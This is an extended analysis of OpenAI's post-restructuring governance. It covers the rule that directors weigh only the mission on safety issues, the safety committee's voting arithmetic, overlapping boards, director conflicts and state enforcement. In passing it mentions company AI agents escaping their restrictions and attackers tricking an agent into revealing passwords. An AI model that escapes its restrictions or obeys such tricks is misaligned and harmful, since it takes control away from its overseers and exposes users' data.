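Suppose the company plans to launch a coding agent on 1 June. In tests, attackers trick the agent into revealing a customer's passwords in 4% of attempts. Engineers say they could reduce this to 0.5% by 1 August, and the finance department estimates that the delay would cost $2 billion in profit. The Foundation, which has a 26% stake, would bear $520 million of the loss, and the other stockholders would bear $1.48 billion.

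Under the default rule, the directors could lawfully choose either date. They might delay the launch because they decide that protecting customers is worth $2 billion, or they might launch in June with a warning and fix the problem later. A court would be very unlikely to overturn either decision.

Under the mission-only rule, the directors must disregard the $2 billion and consider which date would better serve humanity. They could still choose June, for example because they believed the agent would help programmers repair many more security flaws than it created. But choosing June to save the $2 billion would violate the certificate.

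If managers instead describe the password problem to the board as a reliability defect, the board treats the launch date as a commercial matter and the default applies again. The test results and the cost are the same in both cases.

| What the directors might consider | If they treat the delay as a safety issue | Under the default, or if they treat the delay as a commercial matter |
|---|---|---|
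| Stockholders' loss of $2 billion | No | Yes |
| Harm to customers whose passwords leak | Yes, as harm to part of humanity | Yes, as people the company affects |
| Benefits to people who could use the agent sooner | Yes, if they advance the mission | Yes |
| Employees' bonuses for a June launch | No | Yes |
| A less careful competitor launching first | Yes, if this would be worse for humanity | Yes, including the lost sales |

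### Who decides that an issue concerns safety

The directors' duty in the example depends on whether the problem counts as a matter of "safety and security", a term OpenAI has not publicly defined. When a matter comes before the company's board, the directors presumably decide for themselves which duty applies. The committee can settle the question by taking the matter up, since the rule covers the committee's actions and decisions. If the committee asked about the leaked passwords, the directors could hardly keep treating them as a reliability defect.

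Fried and Reiter expect the rule to apply widely, arguing that many AI projects involve some safety issue and that directors will therefore often be free, or even obliged, to ignore profit. This is a plausible reading of the certificate. In practice, though, directors who want to consider costs have a reason to read the rule narrowly. Most launches also raise ordinary questions about price, timing and quality, so a board could deal with the safety issues briefly and spend most of its meeting on revenue.

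Not For Private Gain considers the rule the most important of the 20 concessions that the two states obtained. In September 2026, it rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule because the Hugging Face attack and other incidents cast doubt on whether the company gives safety enough priority.

There is little evidence for that rating. The directors would break the rule only if they considered a safety issue and weighed something other than the mission. A careless decision would not break it if they considered only the mission. OpenAI has not disclosed what its directors discussed before the attack, or whether they knew of the danger.

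The rule binds only the board, as the incident shows. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June were not directors, and as far as outsiders know, the board did not approve the restart on 7 July. Employees under pressure to finish a test can let a deadline influence their decisions without any director considering the matter. The rule affects such decisions only if the directors turn it into instructions for staff.

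### Whether the mission can justify speed

A director who considers only the mission may still want to launch a model quickly. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and people can't benefit from a model until it is released. An earlier launch might speed up medical research or keep a less careful competitor from taking the lead. The rule allows directors to weigh both of these reasons, even though launching earlier would also favor revenue.

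A director might say that he was considering money for the sake of the mission and not for stockholders, because the $2 billion in the example could pay for safety research and the Foundation could spend its $520 million on grants. This argument has some force when a loss would leave the company unable to do its work. But if directors could use it for any lost profit, the rule would exclude almost nothing.

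OpenAI says that in its structure the mission and commercial success "advance together". *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, an essay on the restructuring in The Flaw, asks how anyone moves from thinking that profit and mission are in tension to thinking that they can comfortably coexist. A director who sincerely believes the two coincide could follow the rule and make the same decisions as a director who cares only about profit.

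The OpenAI Charter, which the company promised to use in carrying out its mission, commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project is careful about safety and comes close to building AGI first. This commitment is a reason not to equate the mission with speed, and it led Not For Private Gain to argue in November 2025 that the mission might sometimes require OpenAI not to compete. The group also noted that the commitment is not in the certificate, so it does not legally bind the company.

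The Foundation also has a financial reason to prefer speed, because its warrant for extra shares depends on a steep rise in the company's share price. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee's release decisions. The mission-only rule would not correct this bias, because it applies to the company's board. The Foundation's directors have their own duty to the mission, but they could tell themselves that a richer Foundation serves it.

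It would be difficult to prove what a director considered. Not For Private Gain expresses hope that the attorneys general will require the committee to record its reasons when it makes important decisions, to show that it considered only the mission. The rule would be easier to enforce if the company's board did the same. For instance, if the minutes for a delayed launch included a revenue forecast, the directors would have to explain why they had asked for it.

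### The removal of "safely" from the tax filing

Directors must judge safety issues by the mission alone, so its exact wording matters. In tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI gave its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, released in November 2025, the mission was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

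Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, noticed the change and called it a sign that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of product safety (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He also argued that the two boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety when neither entity's mission mentions it.

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), a Fortune article, compares all the filings. The texts it reproduces show that the word "safely" first appeared in the filing for 2022, although Gioino wrote that every filing before the one for 2024 had contained it. Before 2022, OpenAI wrote of building or deploying "safe AI technology". The filing for 2024 is the first with neither "safe" nor "safely".

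OpenAI had explained its rewording when it announced the restructuring. It said it planned to fulfill the mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI, and that the "words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". The company still mentions safety when it discusses the mission on its website.

The new filing brought the tax form into line with the nonprofit's existing articles of incorporation and did not change its legal mission. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from April 2025, quotes the mission from those articles, which already lacked "safely", and OpenAI (2025) used the same words in its letter to California's attorney general that May.

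The new company's certificate also leaves the word "safe" out of the mission, a more important change that received less attention. The operating agreement of the old for-profit arm described the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". The certificate mentions safe development only among the activities that the company "may also" support. The shorter mission still implies some concern for safety, since it would be hard to argue that a disastrous AGI benefited all of humanity. But the old wording would have made it harder for a director to accept a known danger in return for wider benefits.

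### Who can sue

If the company's directors ignored the rule, very few people could sue them. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. A user harmed by a rushed product might sue the company over the injury, but could not sue its directors for neglecting the mission. The attorneys general have separate powers through their agreements with OpenAI and their supervision of the Foundation.

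Section 367 lets stockholders of a private company sue over the default duty if they together own at least 2% of its shares. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If that was still 26% of the company, the company was worth roughly $770 billion and a 2% stake about $15 billion. Once the company's shares are listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million will be enough.

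Section 367 covers suits to enforce "the balancing requirement". A stockholder who accused the directors of considering profit on a safety issue would be enforcing a different duty, so the section's ownership threshold might not apply. Few investors would want to bring such a case, because they would be objecting to the directors' efforts to make them money. The most likely plaintiffs are investors who lost money when an unsafe release damaged the company, or safety campaigners who had bought shares.

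An investor angry about a costly delay would have more reason to sue but a weaker case. The investor would first have to show that the delay was not really about safety, and then that no sensible person would have approved it. According to Not For Private Gain, no one had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit in any reported case as of May 2025, more than a decade after the state created the form.

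### Whether the rule is too weak or too strong

Legal scholars disagree about whether a PBC is a good way to protect a mission. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the form is "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with goals beyond profit, and that he liked OpenAI's use of it.

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA takes nearly the opposite view in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract LexBlog published. Delaware designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a social purpose, and the law protects directors who give up some profit for it. Goldblatt argues that because OpenAI started with a mission and added profit, the same protection now covers directors who move away from the mission. This criticism is strongest for decisions outside safety, where the default still applies, because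 on safety the certificate requires directors to consider only the mission.

Goldblatt also objects to the rule itself. He thinks the greatest risks include steady commercial pressure that never leads to a formal decision, and government demands that no company can resist. He points to February 2026, when Anthropic resisted the US Department of Defense and OpenAI did not visibly do so, despite having more elaborate safeguards for its mission. He attributes the difference to the convictions of the companies' leaders. One dispute is weak evidence, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's directors would have had to treat the Pentagon deal as a safety issue. Goldblatt does think such safeguards can make failures more visible and more costly.

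Fried and Reiter worry that directors with this much freedom may do too much. They write in a shorter version of their paper that the company's directors must "ignore investors entirely" on safety, and that investors cannot remove the people who control the Foundation. They compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. In the conflict that followed, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. It then gave the partner what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

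Fried and Reiter's second example is Altman's dismissal. He returned, and several researchers known for their concern about safety eventually left. They acknowledge that two cases cannot show that such directors will always fail. The OpenAI case also fits the more common worry that such directors are too weak. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that employees who hold shares push AI companies toward profit. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors already had the legal right to put the mission before investors, but they gave in within days, after about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

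## Who appoints the company's directors, and the overlap between the two boards

In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors could dismiss Altman because their board ran the business. The Foundation's directors now control the company mainly by choosing its board, and most of the directors they have chosen also sit on the Foundation's board. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are on both boards, and three of those nine probably make up a majority of the Safety and Security Committee.

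### Class N stock

OpenAI and the California Attorney General agreed in paragraph 2 of the memorandum that the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors as long as the Foundation holds its Class N stock.

The word "sole" applies to appointing directors but not to removing them, a distinction Delaware News (2025) also made in listing Delaware's conditions. Not For Private Gain attributes this to Article V of the company's certificate, which also lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. The other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, which would be three of today's nine directors. OpenAI did not have to give them this right, because by default in Delaware, if one class of stock elects a director, only that class can vote to remove the director without cause.

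Investors would find it hard to use this right against the Foundation's wishes. At the closing, the other stockholders held 74% of the company. If each share carries one vote, the holders of about nine-tenths of those shares would have had to vote for removal. Microsoft could have blocked it by siding with the Foundation, because the remaining stockholders held only 47%. The Foundation would also choose the replacement, who might share the removed director's views. Not For Private Gain still argues that the right weakens the Foundation's control, since investors could use it against directors who seemed too attached to the mission. Even a failed attempt might make the other directors more cautious.

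Under paragraph 7 of the memorandum, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend Article III of its certificate, which contains the mission;
- sell itself or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other shares that can vote in the election of directors, with some exceptions for Class B common stock;
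- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N stock.

These approvals protect the Foundation's control from the company's board and new investors. They don't give the Foundation a say over the company's budget, products or choice of chief executive. They also provide little independent scrutiny, because the nine company directors who proposed selling a division, for example, would also be a majority of the Foundation board that reviewed the sale.

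The Foundation has also lost its direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* reported that new bylaws require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to vote for dismissal, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough before. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial, calculated that Altman needed the support of only two other directors to keep his job. The company has since added two directors and now has eight non-employee directors. At least six would have to vote for dismissal, so three could prevent it.

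A majority of the Foundation's board could get around this rule by replacing the company directors who supported Altman. But the majority would have to remove several fellow Foundation directors from the company's board to remove one executive.

### What a public offering would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 and said it had not decided on the timing, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reported that Altman had called a listing "the most likely path" on the day the recapitalization closed.

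Selling ordinary shares to the public would not by itself weaken the Foundation's right to appoint directors. That right does not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns, so it would still appoint every director even if its stake fell to 5%. Its ordinary stake has probably shrunk already, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 22.3%.

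Dilution would make it easier for other stockholders to remove a director. With the Foundation at 22.3%, about 86% of the other shares would have to vote for removal, and with the Foundation at 10%, about 74%. A listing could make removal harder, because many small investors never vote. If the certificate requires two-thirds of all shares, rather than two-thirds of the votes cast, a campaign to remove a director could fail because too few stockholders voted.

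The larger risk is that OpenAI rearranges its share classes before the listing, perhaps because banks or large investors ask for a more conventional structure. OpenAI could not reduce the Class N powers without the Foundation's approval, and the Foundation would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these powers will survive, and it wants the Foundation to publish any of the six approvals that the offering requires.

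If OpenAI listed its shares, stock exchange rules might not require it to have a majority of independent directors. US exchanges normally require this, but they exempt a company if one holder has more than half of the votes for its board, and the Foundation appears to meet that test. OpenAI's promise of an independent majority, in paragraph 15 of the memorandum, would therefore still matter after a listing.

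### The members of the two boards

When the recapitalization closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this overlap was meant "to avoid fragmented governance". In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their appointment to a possible listing in 2027. By early September, nine of the Foundation's ten directors sat on both boards.

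Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September brought the overlap to nine of 11, or 82%, slightly below the 88% at the closing. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change to either board since then.

The last column of the table shows commercial ties that Not For Private Gain and the *OpenAI Report Card* have criticized.

| Foundation director | Role at the company | Committee | Commercial ties |
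|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Director | | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Director and chief executive | | Stakes in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Member | Runs Quora, a major customer, and has shares in Cerebras, a supplier |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Director | | |
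| Paul Nakasone | Director | Member | |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi, founder of Global Infrastructure Partners | Director | | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | Probably a member | |
| David Vélez | Director | | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Director | | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Zico Kolter | Non-voting observer | Chair | |
| Paul Christiano | Non-voting observer | Member | |

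The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would be only a non-voting observer at the company, like Kolter. Some reports got this wrong, including Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, which described him as joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit.

Christiano is also an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models, where he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. In a statement published when he joined, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Given those views, he would presumably vote as a committee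 member for a long delay if the evidence supported one.

Christiano's appointment came seven weeks before the deadline for adding a second nonprofit-only director. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that it satisfied the condition, though only "just barely". There is a little doubt because paragraph 14 refers to "at least one current NFP director", and OpenAI had written that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there. Both phrases suggest that one of the original directors would give up a seat at the company, which would have reduced the number of dual directors. OpenAI instead appointed someone new and kept all nine dual directors. But "current" could also mean in office at the deadline, and Christiano was in office then.

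### The votes on a disputed halt

The committee still had four members in November 2025, when O'Brien reported that all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. In June 2026, Inside Philanthropy mentioned the committee in its profiles of D'Angelo and Nakasone but not in that of Seligman, who joined the committee in 2024. OpenAI has not announced that she left, so the committee probably now has five members, three of whom sit on both boards.

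OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the members must attend a meeting, and a majority of those present decides. The chair has no extra vote. The table assumes that everyone attends and that Kolter and Christiano both want to halt a release.

| Period or possibility | Members | Dual directors | Dual directors whose votes are needed for a halt |
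|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to September 2026, without Christiano | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Since Christiano's appointment | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| If Seligman has left | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Christiano's arrival made it easier for the committee to halt a release, although directors who sit on both boards probably still hold a majority of its seats. Kolter used to need the votes of two of these dual directors and now needs only one if Christiano votes with him. The three dual directors can also approve a release together even if the two members with a background in AI safety research object.

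The published terms do not settle what happens if the committee ties. If one dual director were ill, for example, the other four members could split evenly over a new model. The company could not launch the model if it needs the committee's approval first, but it could if it is free to launch unless the committee orders it to stop.

There is no public record of a split vote. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays. At the time of his testimony, only one member of the committee was not a dual director. If the committee voted on those requests in the usual way, at least two of D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman must have supported each one. This is the best evidence that directors who also sit on the company's board will sometimes slow the company down. This evidence is weaker if both requests came before the recapitalization.

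### The votes on the Foundation's board

A director outvoted in the committee could take the argument to the Foundation's full board, which chooses the committee's members and can change its powers, subject to the settlement. With all 11 directors present, a motion needs six votes to pass under Delaware's default rules.

If the committee has five members, six directors are outside it: Taylor, Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. All six also sit on the company's board. They could pass a motion to change the committee by 6 votes to 5 even if all its members opposed it, but any one of the six could defeat the motion by switching sides or abstaining. To stop such a motion, Kolter and Christiano would need four dual directors to also withhold their support.

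The settlement only slightly limits how a majority could change the committee's membership. The chair must be a nonprofit-only director, but the memorandum does not require a second one on the committee. The board could remove Christiano from the committee and still satisfy paragraph 14, as long as he remained on the Foundation's board. Alternatively, it could add Vélez and Vince, which would give the committee five dual directors out of seven.

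The Foundation could argue that it need not give California's attorney general advance notice of a change in the committee's members, because the change leaves the committee's authority the same. The public would probably learn of the change anyway, and removing Christiano after a disagreement over a model would damage OpenAI considerably. The prospect of that damage is a practical restraint, but it would be a weaker one if the membership changed gradually and nobody connected the changes with a particular dispute.

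### Divided loyalty

Most of the Foundation's power over the company depends on its directors being willing to act against the company's board, for example by removing a company director who neglected safety. But nine people sit on both boards, so they would be judging decisions they had made or had let their colleagues make. Not For Private Gain argues that if these dual directors are loyal primarily to the company, the power to appoint and remove directors becomes "effectively meaningless". The group thinks that even conscientious directors would struggle to keep the two roles apart.

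In that case, Class N stock would mainly protect the company's directors from its largest investors. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could have helped fend off a takeover bid from Musk. Such a defense can also protect the mission, which Microsoft or Musk might care less about, but only if the directors it protects serve the mission themselves.

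In October 2025, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, went further and told the Associated Press that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal in 2023 was arguably an attempt to do so, although it failed within days. Kolter's testimony about delays, given seven months after Weissman spoke, is better evidence against his claim.

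### The directors' outside businesses

Six of the 11 Foundation directors have business interests that could affect their judgment, according to the two critical reviews. The *OpenAI Report Card* gives the largest figures for Altman, who holds personal stakes worth over $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These include a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has discussed selling electricity to OpenAI. Altman and D'Angelo also both held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the settlement. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the US securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before a listing.

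Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, according to Inside Philanthropy, but companies that supply it with power or chips benefit when it grows. If OpenAI kept a popular model off the market for six months, it might need fewer chips. That gives an investor in a chip supplier such as Cerebras a small financial reason to oppose the halt.

The customers' interests are less clear. BNY might want a more capable model as soon as possible, but it would also suffer if criminals could use that model to break into its systems, so Vince could have good commercial reasons to support a delay. A customer's chief executive may be more reluctant to embarrass a supplier's management or to lose early access to its products, but neither review contains evidence that this has influenced a vote.

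The commercial ties are also concentrated outside the committee. The two reviews list ties for only one committee member, D'Angelo, who has one of the three votes held by dual directors. If he stayed out of a decision because of his Cerebras shares, the other two dual directors could split the vote evenly with Kolter and Christiano but not outvote them. Five of the six directors outside the committee have commercial ties, and those six could change the committee's membership.

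Whether the company meets its promise of a majority of independent directors depends on which ties count as compromising a director's judgment. Under paragraph 15 of the memorandum, an independent director cannot be an employee or manager, or have a relationship or interest that could compromise his or her judgment. Altman is the only employee among the nine company directors, so the other eight meet the first condition. If every commercial tie in the table counted as compromising, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would be independent, two short of the five needed for a majority.

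Disqualifying a director for any business tie to OpenAI would be too strict. New York Stock Exchange rules allow a director's employer to do business with the listed company if its yearly payments to that company are no more than $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater. A bank with $20 billion in revenue could buy $400 million of services from OpenAI a year without its chief executive failing that test, while a startup with $200 million in revenue would reach the limit at $4 million. By this measure, Vince and Vélez are more likely to qualify as independent than Taylor or D'Angelo, whose companies are smaller and build products on OpenAI's models.

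Under paragraph 15, the company's own board decides whether its directors are independent, so the directors judge one another. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" and asked it to disclose which directors it counts as independent and what standard it uses. Before Vélez and Vince joined, OpenAI had described every Foundation director except Altman as independent on its website, without explaining the standard. Even a perfect standard would leave the overlap between the boards in place, because a director can be independent of the company's managers and still owe duties to its investors.

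### What Delaware law expects of dual directors

Delaware's courts have long allowed people to sit on the boards of both a parent company and its subsidiary. The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, a conglomerate, owned 50.5% of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two directors of both companies used UOP's information to prepare a study, which found that the purchase would be a good investment for Signal at any price up to $24 a share. They did not show the study to UOP's other directors, and Signal paid $21 a share.

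The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the two men had violated their duty to UOP. It held that there is "no dilution" of a director's duty to one company when he or she also serves another. The court said dual directors could avoid the problem by having independent people negotiate for the subsidiary or by staying out of the matter completely. Otherwise, they had to do what was best for both companies.

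OpenAI's defenders have a good argument that the overlap creates no conflict on safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and so must the Foundation's, so what is best for both entities should be the same. Someone on both boards could therefore vote for a halt in both roles without conflicting duties. The overlap causes the most legal difficulty on other subjects. For example, if the Foundation asked the company for 50 engineers free of charge, a company director would have to weigh the cost to investors, while a Foundation director would want the engineers.

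The Foundation could handle such a dispute by letting Kolter and Christiano decide on its behalf, since Delaware law allows a board to delegate many decisions to a small committee. It could also hire its own lawyers. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board has separate lawyers, and OpenAI has not said.

Dual directors have a duty under *Weinberger*, but their neglect of it could go unnoticed. A minority stockholder of UOP brought that case because he had lost money. If OpenAI's dual directors favored the company over the Foundation, the loss would fall on the public, which has to rely on an attorney general to act for it. Investors have lawyers and a direct financial interest, so a dual director who worries about being sued may worry more about them, even where the certificate would protect a decision made for safety.

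### Whether the overlap is normal and useful

Parent companies often put their own directors on a subsidiary's board. This rarely creates a conflict when the parent owns the whole subsidiary, and Delaware law expects the directors of such a subsidiary to manage it for the parent's benefit. Comparing OpenAI to a wholly owned subsidiary is misleading, because outside investors and employees owned 74% of OpenAI's business at the closing and probably own more now.

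When a parent owns only part of a subsidiary, the usual danger is that directors who sit on both boards will favor the parent, as in *Weinberger*. OpenAI's critics fear that its shared directors will instead favor the company over the Foundation. The Foundation has no owners to complain if its directors neglect it, while the company's investors, staff and customers will all notice if a product is late.

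The argument that shared directors know more is stronger. Someone who sits through the company's discussions of computing costs, customers and new models can better judge whether managers are exaggerating how much a delay would hurt the company. Without that knowledge, a Foundation board of outsiders could become timid or make demands the company couldn't meet. OpenAI was presumably referring to problems like these when it mentioned fragmented governance.

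But directors can learn most of this without a vote on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano attend its meetings as observers, and OpenAI evidently thinks this is enough to let Kolter chair the committee. Seven other Foundation directors could also attend as observers if the company recruited people to replace them on its board. Overlap also adds less information than the number of directors suggests, because nine people who hear the same presentation from management have only one source. As far as outsiders know, none of the nine learned in May or June 2026 that the company's agents had escaped their restrictions.

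### The annual training

In paragraph 21 of the memorandum, the Foundation promised to require directors who sit on both boards to attend yearly training on their duties to each. The stated aim is to ensure "that their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That description is accurate for the Foundation and for safety decisions at the company, but less so for the company's other business, where directors must also consider stockholders' returns.

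Good training could still help. A lawyer could walk the directors through an example of a launch on which the two boards disagree, and teach them how to record which board they are acting for, when to meet without the company's managers and when to withdraw from a vote. Not For Private Gain hopes the sessions will focus on practical methods like these. In September 2026 it presumed that OpenAI was complying, though nothing public confirmed that a session had been held.

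The company's chief compliance officer gives the training together with outside lawyers who specialize in corporate and nonprofit governance. This is an odd choice of teachers, because the compliance officer is an employee of the company and would have to tell its directors when they should act against its commercial interests. The outside lawyers could correct for this, but the memorandum does not require that the Foundation choose them or bar the company from using a firm that already works for it. The Foundation could solve the problem cheaply by hiring its own lawyers to lead the sessions.

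Training can help directors recognize a conflict, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors would still sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain wrote in November 2025 that it might be too difficult for directors to separate their loyalties, and that an important test of the Foundation's board would be whether it could recognize this and act on it. One way to act without losing anyone's experience would be for four of the nine to give up their seats at the company and attend its meetings as observers. Six of the Foundation's 11 directors would then have no duties to the company's investors.

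## What the attorneys general secured and can enforce

Jennings and Bonta can take the Foundation's directors to court for neglecting its mission. They used the recapitalization to get many of the Foundation's duties in writing, which should make a breach easier to prove. But OpenAI's promises to share information with them cover little of the safety committee's work, and California's first lawsuit since the deal relies on other laws.

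### The two reviews

Delaware began its review on 9 October 2024, and Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to help with it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she focused on putting safety ahead of the company's financial interests, keeping the nonprofit in control, and getting the nonprofit a fair deal in both money and access to technology.

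California Attorney General Bonta said in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the office had spent a year and a half investigating first the original plan and then the revised one. Taken literally, that means the investigation started in about April 2024, eight months before OpenAI published the original plan.

The two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board together in September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. In the letter, which the journalist Garrison Lovely quoted in his newsletter, Obsolete, they called the deaths "unacceptable". They wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce that requirement. On 27 October, the date of the California memorandum, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users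 in a mental health crisis. Lovely thinks these changes, along with private negotiations, persuaded the two offices not to challenge the deal. Both states also seem to interpret safety as broadly as Kolter does, since their letter concerned an ordinary chatbot and not a model that could help build weapons.

### Where each office gets its power

Bonta relied on California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. The act makes him primarily responsible for supervising charities, including out-of-state ones like the Foundation, for protecting their assets, and for ensuring that they follow their founding documents.

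Suits that Jennings brings on behalf of the Foundation's beneficiaries can lead to drastic remedies. In 1984, after Delaware's attorney general sued, the state's Court of Chancery appointed a new board for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose only trustee had died without a clear successor.

California's position was less certain because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about how directors run a corporation. The coalition that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 argued that the doctrine did not apply, and OpenAI referred in its reply to the doctrine's "purported inapplicability". The parties avoided much of this dispute in the memorandum, where OpenAI accepted a California court's jurisdiction and Bonta accepted that Delaware law defines the duties of the Foundation's directors.

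As charity regulators, both offices supervise the company only through the Foundation. This previously let them oversee the whole business, because the nonprofit managed it. Not For Private Gain argues that their role is now much narrower but may be more active in practice, since they have specific promises to check and regular meetings where they can ask about them.

### The safety conditions in both documents

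OpenAI made nearly the same promises to both states. California's document is an agreement signed by both sides, while Delaware's is a statement that Jennings does not object, provided that OpenAI keeps its commitments. The paragraph numbers differ because California added two paragraphs, one on OpenAI's headquarters and one on charitable assets in the state.

Not For Private Gain matched the paragraphs and quoted Delaware's paragraph 6 in full. The other differences in the table are based on the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, which may omit some of the statement's wording.

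| Condition | California | Delaware | Difference in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mission counts on safety | ¶8 | ¶6 | California refers to the company's "Board", Delaware to its "directors" |
| The committee belongs to the Foundation and has an approval right | ¶9 | ¶7 | Delaware's summary rules out moving the committee to the company, but omits the approval right |
| The chair observes the company's board | ¶10 | ¶8 | California specifies extra papers on the safety of "AI and of Artificial General Intelligence"; Delaware's summary just says safety and security |
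| The committee can halt releases | ¶11 | ¶9 | No significant difference |
| The Foundation can use the company's staff and technology | ¶13 | ¶11 | California limits this to what the Foundation "reasonably requires"; Delaware's summary has no such limit |
| A second nonprofit-only director | ¶14 | ¶12 | California refers to a "current" director; Delaware's summary does not |
| Annual public report | ¶17 | ¶15 | None known |
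| Regular meetings | ¶18 | ¶16 | None known |
| 21 days' notice of certain changes | ¶19 | ¶17 | Only California includes moving a headquarters out of the state |

Most of these differences are small, but "Directors" may be slightly stronger than "Board" in the mission-only rule. If one director argued for a launch because of its revenue, but the board recorded only safety reasons, the word "Directors" would make it easier to accuse that director of breaking the promise to Delaware.

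### What OpenAI must tell California, and when

| Information | Who provides it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The contract giving the committee its approval right, and material amendments | Not specified | "Promptly" |
| Material changes to the committee's authority | The Foundation | In advance, with no minimum period |
| A change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in Class N rights, or a headquarters leaving California | The Foundation | 21 days before it consents |
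| Operations and progress toward the mission | Senior company staff and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee | At quarterly meetings with the company and twice-yearly meetings with the Foundation |
| A public report on progress toward the mission | The company | At least once a year |

The list of changes that require 21 days' notice does not include changes to the committee's authority, so the rules in paragraph 20 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, which apply only to 21-day notices, do not cover them. Under those rules, a notice counts as filed only if it contains all the facts that the attorney general needs to evaluate the change. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. or on a weekend counts from the next business day.

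If the Foundation's board wanted to limit the committee to reviewing public releases, it could email Bonta's office on a Friday evening and pass the resolution on Saturday, and OpenAI could argue that this was "advance notice". Bonta could reply that notice is useless if nobody has time to read it, and a judge might well agree, but he would have to win that argument after the board had acted. If the Foundation instead planned to move its headquarters to Texas, the same email would not count as notice until Monday, and the board would then have to wait three weeks.

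The attorney general's right to 21 days' notice of a change does not give him a veto. Under paragraph 20, the Foundation pays his costs of "making the determination", but the parties did not explain what he determines or what happens if he disapproves. To stop the change, he would probably have to persuade OpenAI or go to court before the 21 days ran out.

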